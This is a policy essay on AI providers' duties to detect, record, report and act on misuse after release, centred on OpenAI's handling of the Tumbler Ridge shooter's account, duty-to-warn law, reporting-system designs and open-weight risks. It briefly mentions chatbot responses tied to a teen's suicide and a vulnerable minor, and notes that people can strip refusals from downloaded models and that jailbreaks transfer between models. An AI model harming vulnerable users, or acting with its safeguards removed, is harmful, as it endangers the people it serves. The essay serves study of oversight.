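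Removing duplicates takes work even when the records are public. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates and merged 115 of them into others. They linked records by identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles, and a person reviewed every proposed link. The OECD monitor gathers articles for four days after an event. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor will probably treat later articles as a separate event, so a death, the resulting lawsuit and the verdict can be counted as three incidents.

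People can also sabotage public reporting by filing false reports. In the earlier example, 24 reports were enough to produce a signal, and a rival company could make up that many in an afternoon. A dishonest provider could also hide its own model's problems by filing hundreds of false reports about other models. Dai and colleagues compare the danger to "review bombing", in which crowds flood a product with hostile reviews.

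A regulator could ask for a transcript of the conversation and have the provider check it against its records. But this would let the accused company influence which reports count, and the company may have deleted the records or never had them. For a downloaded model, the regulator could rerun the prompt on the same model file, though this would not prove that the answer had hurt anyone. The regulator could reasonably calculate signals from verified reports and keep unverified ones as leads, because discarding them would also exclude victims who have no transcript.

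### Harms too rare to count

Counting incidents cannot give a useful warning of the worst misuse. If a newly released model doubled the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 1% to 2%, the yearly count would most likely be zero both before and after the release. A regulator that waited for three reports would probably wait decades, and the first report would already describe a catastrophe.

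Even a large number of minor reports, such as complaints about rude answers, shows very little about whether a model can help someone culture a virus. Investigating a single failed attempt to do so can show much more. Investigators would want to know which copy of the model the person used, whether its safeguards had failed or been removed, what help it gave beyond what a textbook offers, and whether other models have the same weakness. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that developers can collect comprehensive data about incidents involving their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse an incident if the developer keeps the records private. News articles seldom contain enough detail to substitute for those records.

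In Anthropic's chikungunya case, investigators followed up the grant application and found the platform behind it. In a table of statistics, the application would have been one of many blocked requests. They could find the platform because the requests had passed through Anthropic's own service. If the scientists had used a downloaded model, the evidence would have been on their own computers, and investigators would have needed an informant or a search warrant to get it.

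## What a provider must do once it knows of misuse

Once a provider learns of misuse, its duties depend on how much it knows, whether anyone is in danger and whether it still controls the model. A California court may soon have to apply older law on these points to OpenAI, which closed a ChatGPT user's account and did not tell the police. About eight months after the account was closed, the user carried out a school shooting in Canada.

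### Suspicion, knowledge and what a provider should have known

A provider suspects misuse if it has signs of it but cannot be sure. It has actual knowledge if someone at the company is aware of facts that show the misuse. It has constructive knowledge if nobody at the company is aware of the misuse, but a reasonably careful company in its position would be.

When Alder's classifier flags one script in which a caller poses as a grandson, Alder has a suspicion. Alder has actual knowledge once an employee reads all forty conversations and recognises the fraud. If nobody reviews the flags for three months, a court could find that Alder should have known. It is less clear whether a company "knows" what only its software has detected.

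A provider may have to report on suspicion alone. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that stores content for its users must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is uncertain whether this duty covers private chats. Signatories of the Code of Practice must also report a serious incident even if they are not yet sure that their model was involved.

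Some duties begin when a provider actually knows of misuse, such as the US duty to report child sexual abuse material. In the EU, a hosting service that knows of illegal content can lose its protection from liability unless it quickly removes the content. But knowing about misuse does not by itself make a company an accomplice. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist group's attack merely by knowing that the group used their services and failing to stop this.

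Constructive knowledge matters mainly in negligence lawsuits, in which victims seek compensation from a company for failing to take reasonable care. The victims must also show that the company owed them a duty, which is difficult when someone else committed the crime.

American courts can treat a company's "wilful blindness" to a fact as actual knowledge of it. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A provider that switched off a fraud classifier because it disliked the results might meet this test, but one that had never built a classifier probably would not.

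### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral, according to a letter from its vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

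Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found the shooter's second account only after the shooter was publicly named. It then gave the account to the police. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether its software had flagged that account too. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Mark Follman, a *Mother Jones* journalist who has read much of the chat history, has asked OpenAI and received no answer.

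In the letter, OpenAI also wrote that it had made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account it closed in June. OpenAI had been revising its procedures for several months, so some of the changes probably came before the shooting. If so, it could have applied them to accounts it had already closed, but OpenAI mentioned no such review in the letter. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister asked for a review of every message flagged in the previous year.

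Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in California. Staff and students from the school filed 30 more in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

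The province announced its own lawsuit in July and had filed it by 21 September. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. No court has ruled on the allegation. *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

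OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that the claims belong in British Columbia. It points out that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental health care, gun rules and schools, and that many of the witnesses are there. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general when the province sued, said that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the account.

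### The dispute over the chat records

Sharma said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's conversations. British Columbia's privacy commissioner also asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. OpenAI has challenged the order in the province's Supreme Court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). OpenAI's policy is to give governments user data only in response to a valid legal demand or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

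In California, OpenAI tried to keep the chat logs sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of its request on 3 December 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Corley ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. Her order does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

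If the logs of the June conversations contain only violent fantasies, OpenAI's decision will look more reasonable. If they contain a plan, the court will have to ask why trained reviewers, or their managers, did not consider it credible.

### Proposals to change Canadian law

Canadian federal ministers warned OpenAI in February that they would legislate unless it quickly changed its procedures, according to The Logic. On 10 June they introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would require companies behind chatbots to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). They would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting, and a new commission could audit and penalise them, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and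 AI chatbots*.

In September, British Columbia Attorney General Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

Before the bill appeared, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that companies should publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of reports they make to the police. If those standards prove too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Disclosure would have let Canadians debate OpenAI's threshold before the shooting, though it would not have required the company to contact anyone.

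### From therapists to chatbots

The best legal precedent for a duty to warn involves a therapist. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist notified the campus police, who briefly detained the student and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later.

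In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Applied to a provider, the argument has three premises:

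- The provider has a special relationship with the user.
- It knows, or should know, that the user is a serious danger to an identifiable person or group.
- It can do something that would probably prevent the harm.

The provider's relationship with the user matters because American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. Chatbot users confide in the service, sometimes for months, and the provider reserves the right to review what they write. But a therapist accepts each patient and forms a professional judgement about them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users whom its staff never meet. Email companies also store intimate messages, and they are not regarded as their customers' therapists.

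The premise is more convincing once trained staff have read a conversation to decide whether the user is dangerous. The company has then made much the same judgement as a therapist, though from text alone. Under Canadian law, bars can owe a duty to people whom a drunk customer injures on the way home, but the Supreme Court of Canada declined in *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006) to impose one on the hosts of a private party. Bars profit from the drinking and can be expected to monitor it. Similarly, a provider profits from its hosted chatbot and can be expected to monitor its use.

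The victims may not need to show a special relationship if the chatbot itself made the danger worse, because they would then be claiming that OpenAI's product contributed to the attack, not just that OpenAI failed to act. Corley says a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

Courts disagree about how precisely the provider must be able to identify the danger. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a teenager in custody had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. The county released him, and he killed a child there. California's highest court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened a specific victim. The state's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person. By contrast, Washington's highest court extended the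 duty in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) to foreseeable victims whom the patient had not threatened by name.

Knowing the potential victim's name matters more for warning the victim than for calling the police, who can visit the user. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist reveal a man's plan to kill sex workers in one Vancouver neighbourhood. The court accepted a group as a specific enough target, provided that the danger was clear, serious and imminent. The students of one school would presumably qualify as well. But the decision permitted disclosure without requiring it. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge also came about eight months after OpenAI's review in June, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that no danger was imminent then. That defence would be weaker if the shooter's second account showed her plans developing and the company's software had flagged the account.

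British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." That is possible, but the campus police in the *Tarasoff* case did get a call and let the student go. If officers had visited the shooter in June, they might have found no grounds to act. The duty requires only reasonable care. To win compensation, however, the plaintiffs would generally have to show that a report would more likely than not have prevented the tragedy, which may be harder to prove than carelessness.

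On these premises, the case for a duty is strongest when a provider's own reviewers conclude that a user is a credible danger, and weak when the only evidence is a flag that no one has reviewed.

### What a mistaken report costs

Suppose a provider reports 100 users a year to the police under a strict standard, and ten of them would have attacked someone. It then relaxes the standard and reports 2,000, of whom 15 would have. The change could prevent five more attacks, but the police would investigate 1,895 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 379 for each additional attacker.

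The harm a report to the police can do depends on how they respond. A phone call does little harm, but armed officers at the home of a teenager in a mental health crisis could cause the death they came to prevent. Even a polite investigation can do lasting damage. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

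Geist warns that low thresholds for reporting could expose users to "police investigations or worse", and that the same rule would presumably extend to email and stored documents. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says reporting is a last resort that begins only when harm is already imminent, and would put more effort into safer design and earlier risk assessments.

Reporting can also drive away the people it is meant to catch. The dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* feared that patients would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5%. This is only one study, and its finding may not apply to chatbots, since using one is not the same as being in treatment. But a user who fears being reported can switch to a downloaded model that no company monitors.

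### Corrective steps and where they work

| Step | Model on the provider's service | Weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the police or a likely victim | Possible if account details identify the user | Possible only if someone else identifies the user |
| Warn customers | Can reach every account holder | Reaches known hosts and registered downloaders |
| Suspend the user | Works until the user opens another account | Impossible |
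| Repair a safeguard | Protects all traffic at once | Protects only those who install the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Ends its use on the service | Stops downloads from the provider's own page |
| Request a takedown | Useful if someone has leaked the weights | Removes a copy from one site |

Suspension is the easiest step but, as Tumbler Ridge showed, it is not enough if the user is dangerous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a ban may include closing the user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones, and that users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

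Repairing a safeguard makes sense when many people share a jailbreak, because closing one account doesn't stop the others from using it. Withdrawing the model makes sense when the model itself has a fault that the provider cannot quickly fix, but honest customers lose access too. If the model runs on another company's cloud, the provider may have to ask that company to take any of these steps.

When a provider learns of a dangerous copy of its open-weight model, it can keep the evidence, tell the authorities and request a takedown. It can also give the file's hash and a description of the danger to companies that host its models, some of which may be running the copy without knowing what was removed from it. If the provider has a fix, it can publish it and email everyone who registered to download the original.

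None of this will stop a person who already has the model file and wants to misuse it. The most effective thing the provider can still do is apply what it has learned to its next release. If strangers removed one model's safeguards in an afternoon, the provider knows they can probably do the same to a more capable successor built the same way, and it would have great difficulty claiming that the resulting misuse was unforeseeable.

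### When it pays not to look

If a provider is liable only for misuse it knows about, it can save money by not looking for misuse. Suppose that ten users of a hosted model plan attacks in a year. A provider that doesn't look for them stops none. A provider that looks finds eight, stops six and carelessly dismisses the other two as harmless. If a court awards $50 million for each attack for which a provider is liable, the provider that looked owes $100 million and the one that didn't owes nothing.

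| Rule | Liability if it looks | Liability if it does not look |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for what it knew | $100 million | Nothing |
| Also liable for what it should have known | $100 million | $400 million |

Under the first rule, the provider that searched for misuse pays $100 million more than the careless provider, even though it prevented six attacks. Under the second rule, the careless provider pays for the harm caused by the eight attackers a reasonable search would have found.

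A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI will find it harder to claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge case, where its staff had reviewed the account, so in that respect its monitoring has weakened its legal position.

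A duty to look for misuse would stop providers from using ignorance as a defence. A legislature could impose one by statute, or courts could reach a similar result by holding providers responsible for what they should have known. But a provider that fears liability for every missed attacker will report almost everyone. US banks must look for suspicious transactions, and the law protects them from lawsuits over their reports. Financial institutions there filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

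Legal protection for good-faith reports helps a company that hesitates to report a user for fear of being sued, but not one that reviewed a user's activity, decided against a report and turned out to be wrong. Geist would judge the second company by its procedures and whether it followed them. A law could do the same by protecting decisions that trained reviewers made promptly and recorded with their reasons. It would not excuse leaders who overruled their reviewers without a good reason, as British Columbia alleges happened. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a more limited protection, under which intermediaries do not lose their immunity merely because they voluntarily search for illegal content.

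Employees also need protection, because they may be the only people who know that the company ignored a warning. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, and allows anonymous reports. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who disclose a catastrophic risk, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people and injured 27, did not reach that threshold.

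A rule that filing a report does not admit fault removes a smaller obstacle. US regulations on drug and device reports include such a rule. Federal courts also generally do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, which should make it easier for OpenAI to tighten its criteria after a shooting. But the no-fault rule covers only the report, and a victim's lawyer can still demand the underlying conversations and the reviewers' notes. A company that fears those records still has the same reason not to create them, unless the law also requires it to look for misuse.

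## How far the duty should reach

The case for making providers monitor their models after release rests on four premises:

1. Some serious harms appear only after release.
2. The provider can find them more cheaply than anyone else.
3. Finding them lets someone reduce the harm.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost in money, privacy and openness.

All four arguments are fairly convincing for a model that runs on the provider's own service. Each fails at some point for downloadable weights, though not always badly enough to remove the duty.

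### Harms that testing misses

Some harms take longer to develop than any test lasts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that fixed tests before release cannot detect gradual harms such as emotional dependence, even in principle. That goes a little too far, since the paper's own proposal includes automated simulations, which might catch some of these harms even though a simulated user cannot become lonely. The paper also points out that testers are mostly adult professionals, who may recognise manipulation that a child would take for ordinary conversation.

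A provider that hosts fine-tuning cannot test a tuned model until the customer's data exists, but it can test each one before the customer uses it. Monitoring is therefore needed mainly for misuse and for damage the tests did not cover. A copy licensed to a cloud company can cause the same unforeseen harms as the original, and the cloud company's customers may connect it to tools that the provider never tried.

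Developers don't need monitoring to discover the best-known danger of downloadable weights, which is that people can remove a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own models before release, for example by fine-tuning them maliciously, and measure what the altered versions can do. Few developers seem to do this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten popular open-weight language models from 2025 and found such tests reported only for OpenAI's gpt-oss, though other developers may have run them without saying so.

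These tests cannot cover tools that nobody has built yet. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have. A downloaded model can therefore become more dangerous without any change to its weights, which is a good reason to reassess it after release.

### Who can find the harm most cheaply

A provider already processes every message on its own service, and nobody else can compare all the accounts, but its software will still miss a lot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered service faults rather than misuse, but the defrauding of a pensioner is even harder for the provider's software to detect. The provider is well placed to find the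 conversation in which a gang writes its scam script, while banks and the police are better placed to find the victims.

The provider's advantage is greatest with hosted fine-tuning, where it has the training data, the tuned model and the later traffic. With licensed copies, the cloud company usually has the traffic and can search it more easily. Complaints are also likely to reach other companies first. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll on faulty products in which 81% of consumers who had a problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. A bank's customer will probably complain to the bank about its chatbot, without knowing whose model it uses.

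A sharing platform could search its files for public copies of open-weight models once on behalf of all providers. If ten providers each ran their own search, they would repeat much of the same work. But a provider is better at judging which copies of its model matter, because it knows what the original could do without its safeguards.

Nobody is well placed to find private copies. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at how people misuse similar hosted models to infer what they may be doing with downloaded ones. OpenAI could do this for gpt-oss because it also runs ChatGPT. A company that only publishes weights would need its competitors to share what they find.

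### Whether anyone can act on a finding

A provider that finds misuse on its own service can block it the same day, whether or not the customer has fine-tuned the model. If the misuse involves a licensed copy, whoever finds it has to report it to the party that can suspend the customer.

Research on data breaches offers some evidence that compulsory reporting can reduce harm. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study which found that when US states made companies report breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches. An AI law that exempted all harm from modified models would create a similar loophole.

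However, reporting a problem does not ensure that it gets fixed. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents prompt any visible response.

For downloadable weights, this premise mostly fails, because the provider cannot repair or recall the copies. But other people may still be able to use what the provider learns. If a provider learned that an altered copy could help design a dangerous virus, it could warn companies that make DNA to order, which could then tighten their checks on customers' sequences.

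### What monitoring is worth

The benefit of monitoring depends on the harm that testing missed (*H*), the share of it that monitoring finds (*f*) and the share of the found harm that someone can prevent (*r*):

- benefit = H × f × r

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hosted model and a downloadable model would each cause $100 million of harm a year. Monitoring the hosted model finds 80% of the harm, and the provider prevents three-quarters of what it finds, a benefit of $60 million. A search for the downloadable model finds the public copies responsible for half of the harm, but takedowns and warnings prevent only 2% of that half, a benefit of $1 million. Even this weak remedy can justify the search, because one employee and some computing time would cost much less than $1 million.

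Finding private copies of a model would require software that reports what people type on their own computers. This would be an enormous intrusion, and anyone who wanted to misuse the model could delete the software.

Privacy is also a reason to limit monitoring on a provider's own service. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details even from anonymised records. Scanning traffic automatically and storing it briefly to look for serious misuse is probably worth this risk, but keeping every conversation for years probably isn't. For licensed copies, if the cloud company already searches its own archive for misuse, a second archive at the provider would increase the risk of a leak without adding much protection.

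### The fear of deterring open release

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in 2024 that a California bill would harm open-source AI, partly by making developers responsible for misuse they could not predict. In September 2024, the governor vetoed the bill and asked Li to help lead a report on how the state should regulate AI.

The worry is reasonable, because open weights have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully replace. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can check developers' claims, researchers can study how a model works inside, and organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises. People can also adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. If a legal duty led a provider to keep its next model private, all these users would lose out, while uncensored copies of its older models would still circulate.

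How strongly a duty deters providers from releasing models depends on what it requires. Liability for every misuse of a downloaded model could be ruinous, and providers could not limit it by taking care after release. A duty to search the main sharing sites, test popular copies and pass on evidence has a predictable cost that a company like Meta could easily afford.

Monitoring would be a noticeable burden for a university laboratory, so the duty should depend on what the model can do, as Tse and colleagues propose for safety measures in general. They would require the most intensive evaluation and monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below that level. A threshold based on company size would work less well, because a small company can have a hugely influential model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer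 and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek as an example.

A threshold based on capability would exclude many small models that can write fraudulent letters. This seems acceptable, because searching for copies would do little to stop the letters. The duty to search could also end once people can freely download much more capable models without safeguards, since the older copies would then add little danger.

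### Giving the work to someone else

Others argue that the people closest to the harm should do the monitoring. Hacker and Holweg would make some modifiers responsible for the risks they create. According to Wei and Heim, China's 2023 rules on generative AI say that companies offering AI services must give users a way to report problems and must report illegal content to the government. Tse and colleagues would have hosting platforms share the work of reducing risks. Sidhu and colleagues argue that monitoring needs several organisations because none of them can see every sign of harm.

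Each alternative to the provider as monitor has a serious weakness. Organisations such as hospitals can monitor the models they fine-tune, but Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI they used, and only 9% of small firms did. People who deliberately remove a model's safeguards have even less reason to monitor it. Platforms have the model files but not the provider's test results. Governments can combine reports from rival companies, but the EU's enforcement unit is too small to do much monitoring itself.

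These groups should therefore have duties in addition to the provider's. When companies share responsibility, each may assume that another is monitoring, so a law should assign each task to one company and require the others to pass on what they know.

### Restricting release

A provider could decide not to publish a dangerous model's weights if nobody could monitor or recall the model afterwards. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, would suspend release of the most dangerous models, those that cross a "red line". They would allow full release if the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. For models in between, they suggest staged release or access only for approved users.

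One example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access and offered an API, and it released the weights publicly only after the safety evaluations were complete. Releasing a model in stages lets a provider learn from real users while it can still change its plans. But a patient attacker can wait for the weights, so a trial period without incidents is weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

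Casper and colleagues describe ways for a provider to keep some control for longer. The provider could let users run part of a model on their own devices and keep the rest on its server, but the constant exchange of data slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the part on the server. Another approach encrypts the model so that it works only with inputs the provider has processed, but current methods are practical only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters.

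Leaving dangerous information out of the training data may be more practical. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological threats, and one method took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. But filtering was ineffective in an experiment with gpt-oss, and a user can still give a filtered model the missing information in a document.

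Opponents of restricting release can argue that restraint by one company achieves little. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that competition between companies and countries discourages individual developers from holding back. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in 2025 on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well, so withholding gpt-oss would not have kept that knowledge from anyone who could download those models.

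This argument is weaker for a model that is clearly more capable than anything people can already download, because withholding it changes what an attacker can get. The argument can also justify too much risk if every provider compares its model only with the latest release. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even when each one looks acceptable.

### Designs for a reporting system

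Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. A government system would collect the reports and share them with agencies that have relevant expertise. It would begin with a narrow list of harms and expand it as officials learned more. They also suggest that a developer could avoid some compulsory reports by doing enough verifiable testing before release and publishing a summary. This exemption seems unwise, since the main purpose of reporting is to find what the tests missed.

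Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail and pesticides. They found that a system rarely works well for both learning and punishment, because a company that expects a fine has reason to hide its mistakes. They suggest governments may need separate systems for the two purposes. Regulators usually receive compulsory reports of severe harm, while an agency with no power to punish can be better at collecting voluntary reports of near misses.

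NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has received more than two million reports. Legal protection also seems to encourage reporting. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report. But when NASA began running a similar system for railways, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. AI may turn out more like rail, because AI companies guard information from competitors and have almost none of the trade unions that help run some aviation programmes. A purely voluntary system might therefore attract few companies.

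Sidhu and colleagues propose that the body receiving reports give each incident a number linking its initial, follow-up and final reports, and that reporters mark key facts as known, estimated or unknown. Companies would also set targets for how quickly they detect incidents, with stricter targets for riskier systems. Of the eleven AI developers whose published safety policies the researchers reviewed, six clearly described a channel for reports, but only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described a way to trace models or their outputs downstream.

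Ziosi and colleagues set out unsolved problems rather than a complete system. They worry that regulators will receive more reports than they can handle. They collect remedies from other researchers, including having companies state in each report how far they have repaired the damage, and preparing emergency procedures for returning to an earlier version of a model.

| Work | Who reports | To whom | How soon | Protection |
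|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Developers must; users may | A government system that informs other agencies | No fixed deadline | Confidentiality for companies; legal protection for outside researchers |
| Wei and Heim | Companies for severe harm; many others voluntarily | A regulator for severe harm; possibly a separate agency for learning | Soon after discovery, with details later | Anonymity or confidentiality where useful; limited protection from liability |
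| Sidhu and colleagues | Developers, deployers, users or third parties | An outside body | In stages, with no fixed deadline | Limits on personal data in monitoring records |
| Ziosi and colleagues | Left open | Regulators, vendors and companies using the model | Left open | Protection for good-faith evaluators |

None of these works sets a deadline in days, but the EU and three American states have already set one. It would be more useful to add a deadline for cloud companies to pass serious cases to a model's provider, like the five-day rule for drug distributors.

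Outside researchers need protection because companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that reveal safety flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour in March 2024, according to Bommasani and colleagues. They also want reports of flaws to reach other developers, because a jailbreak for one model often works on others.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

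In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

People with this kind of access could check things that an incident report would not reveal, such as whether anyone reads the alerts or how often managers overrule reviewers, but only if the agreement covers monitoring. They also cannot see anything hidden from the company, including private copies of gpt-oss and the prompts of Anthropic's customers on AWS.

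Bank examiners usually work for a government that can punish a bank for shutting them out, but METR has no such power over Anthropic or OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that an evaluation is less independent if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, defines the scope or can block publication. Anthropic has given up the power to block METR's reports. Ziosi and colleagues discuss remedies including shared funding, a list from which a regulator assigns evaluators in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. They are also concerned that only a few organisations have the necessary expertise, which METR's presence at both companies illustrates.

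### Practicable duties for each form of access

In the table, "law" means the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, unless a cell names another law. "Code" means a commitment by signatories of the Code of Practice. "Proposal" means a named work recommends the measure. "Inference" means the measure follows from the four premises, but no law or named proposal clearly requires it.

| Access | Look | Record | Report | Act |
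|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | Scan traffic and compare accounts, because the provider already processes every message. Code for systemic risks; inference for serious fraud | Keep incident evidence, because investigators need it. Law. Store other traffic briefly, because some misuse appears only across messages. Inference | Report serious incidents, because the provider may have the only full record. Law; also California law for a narrower set of events | Block misuse, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, because the provider controls it. Law for systemic risks; inference for other serious harm |
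| Hosted fine-tuning | Check the training data and the tuned model, because each check can miss what the other finds. Code for systemic risks; inference for other serious harm | Log each modification, so that investigators can trace a later failure. Proposal by Sidhu and colleagues | Report serious incidents, because the provider still runs the model. Law, on the most likely reading | Disable a dangerous tuned model, because it never leaves the service. Law for systemic risks; inference for other serious harm |
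| Licensed copy on another company's cloud | Have the cloud company scan traffic, because it usually has the only access. Inference | Have the cloud company keep flagged traffic, because a second archive would add to the privacy risk. Inference | Have the provider report serious incidents it learns of, because its model was involved. Law. Have the cloud company inform it quickly, because it may not know otherwise. Inference | Have the cloud company suspend customers and the provider supply repairs, because each controls a different part. Inference |
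| Downloadable weights | Monitor public copies, because this is cheap, but not private ones, because nobody can find them reliably. Proposal by Tse and colleagues; an example in the Code | Keep file hashes, parentage and test results, because a public page can disappear. Inference | Report serious incidents the provider learns of, because the person who altered the copy may not. Law, though its application to altered copies is unsettled | Warn hosts and request takedowns, because recall is impossible. Inference. Delay or withhold weights that are too dangerous, because release is irreversible. Proposal by Tse and colleagues |
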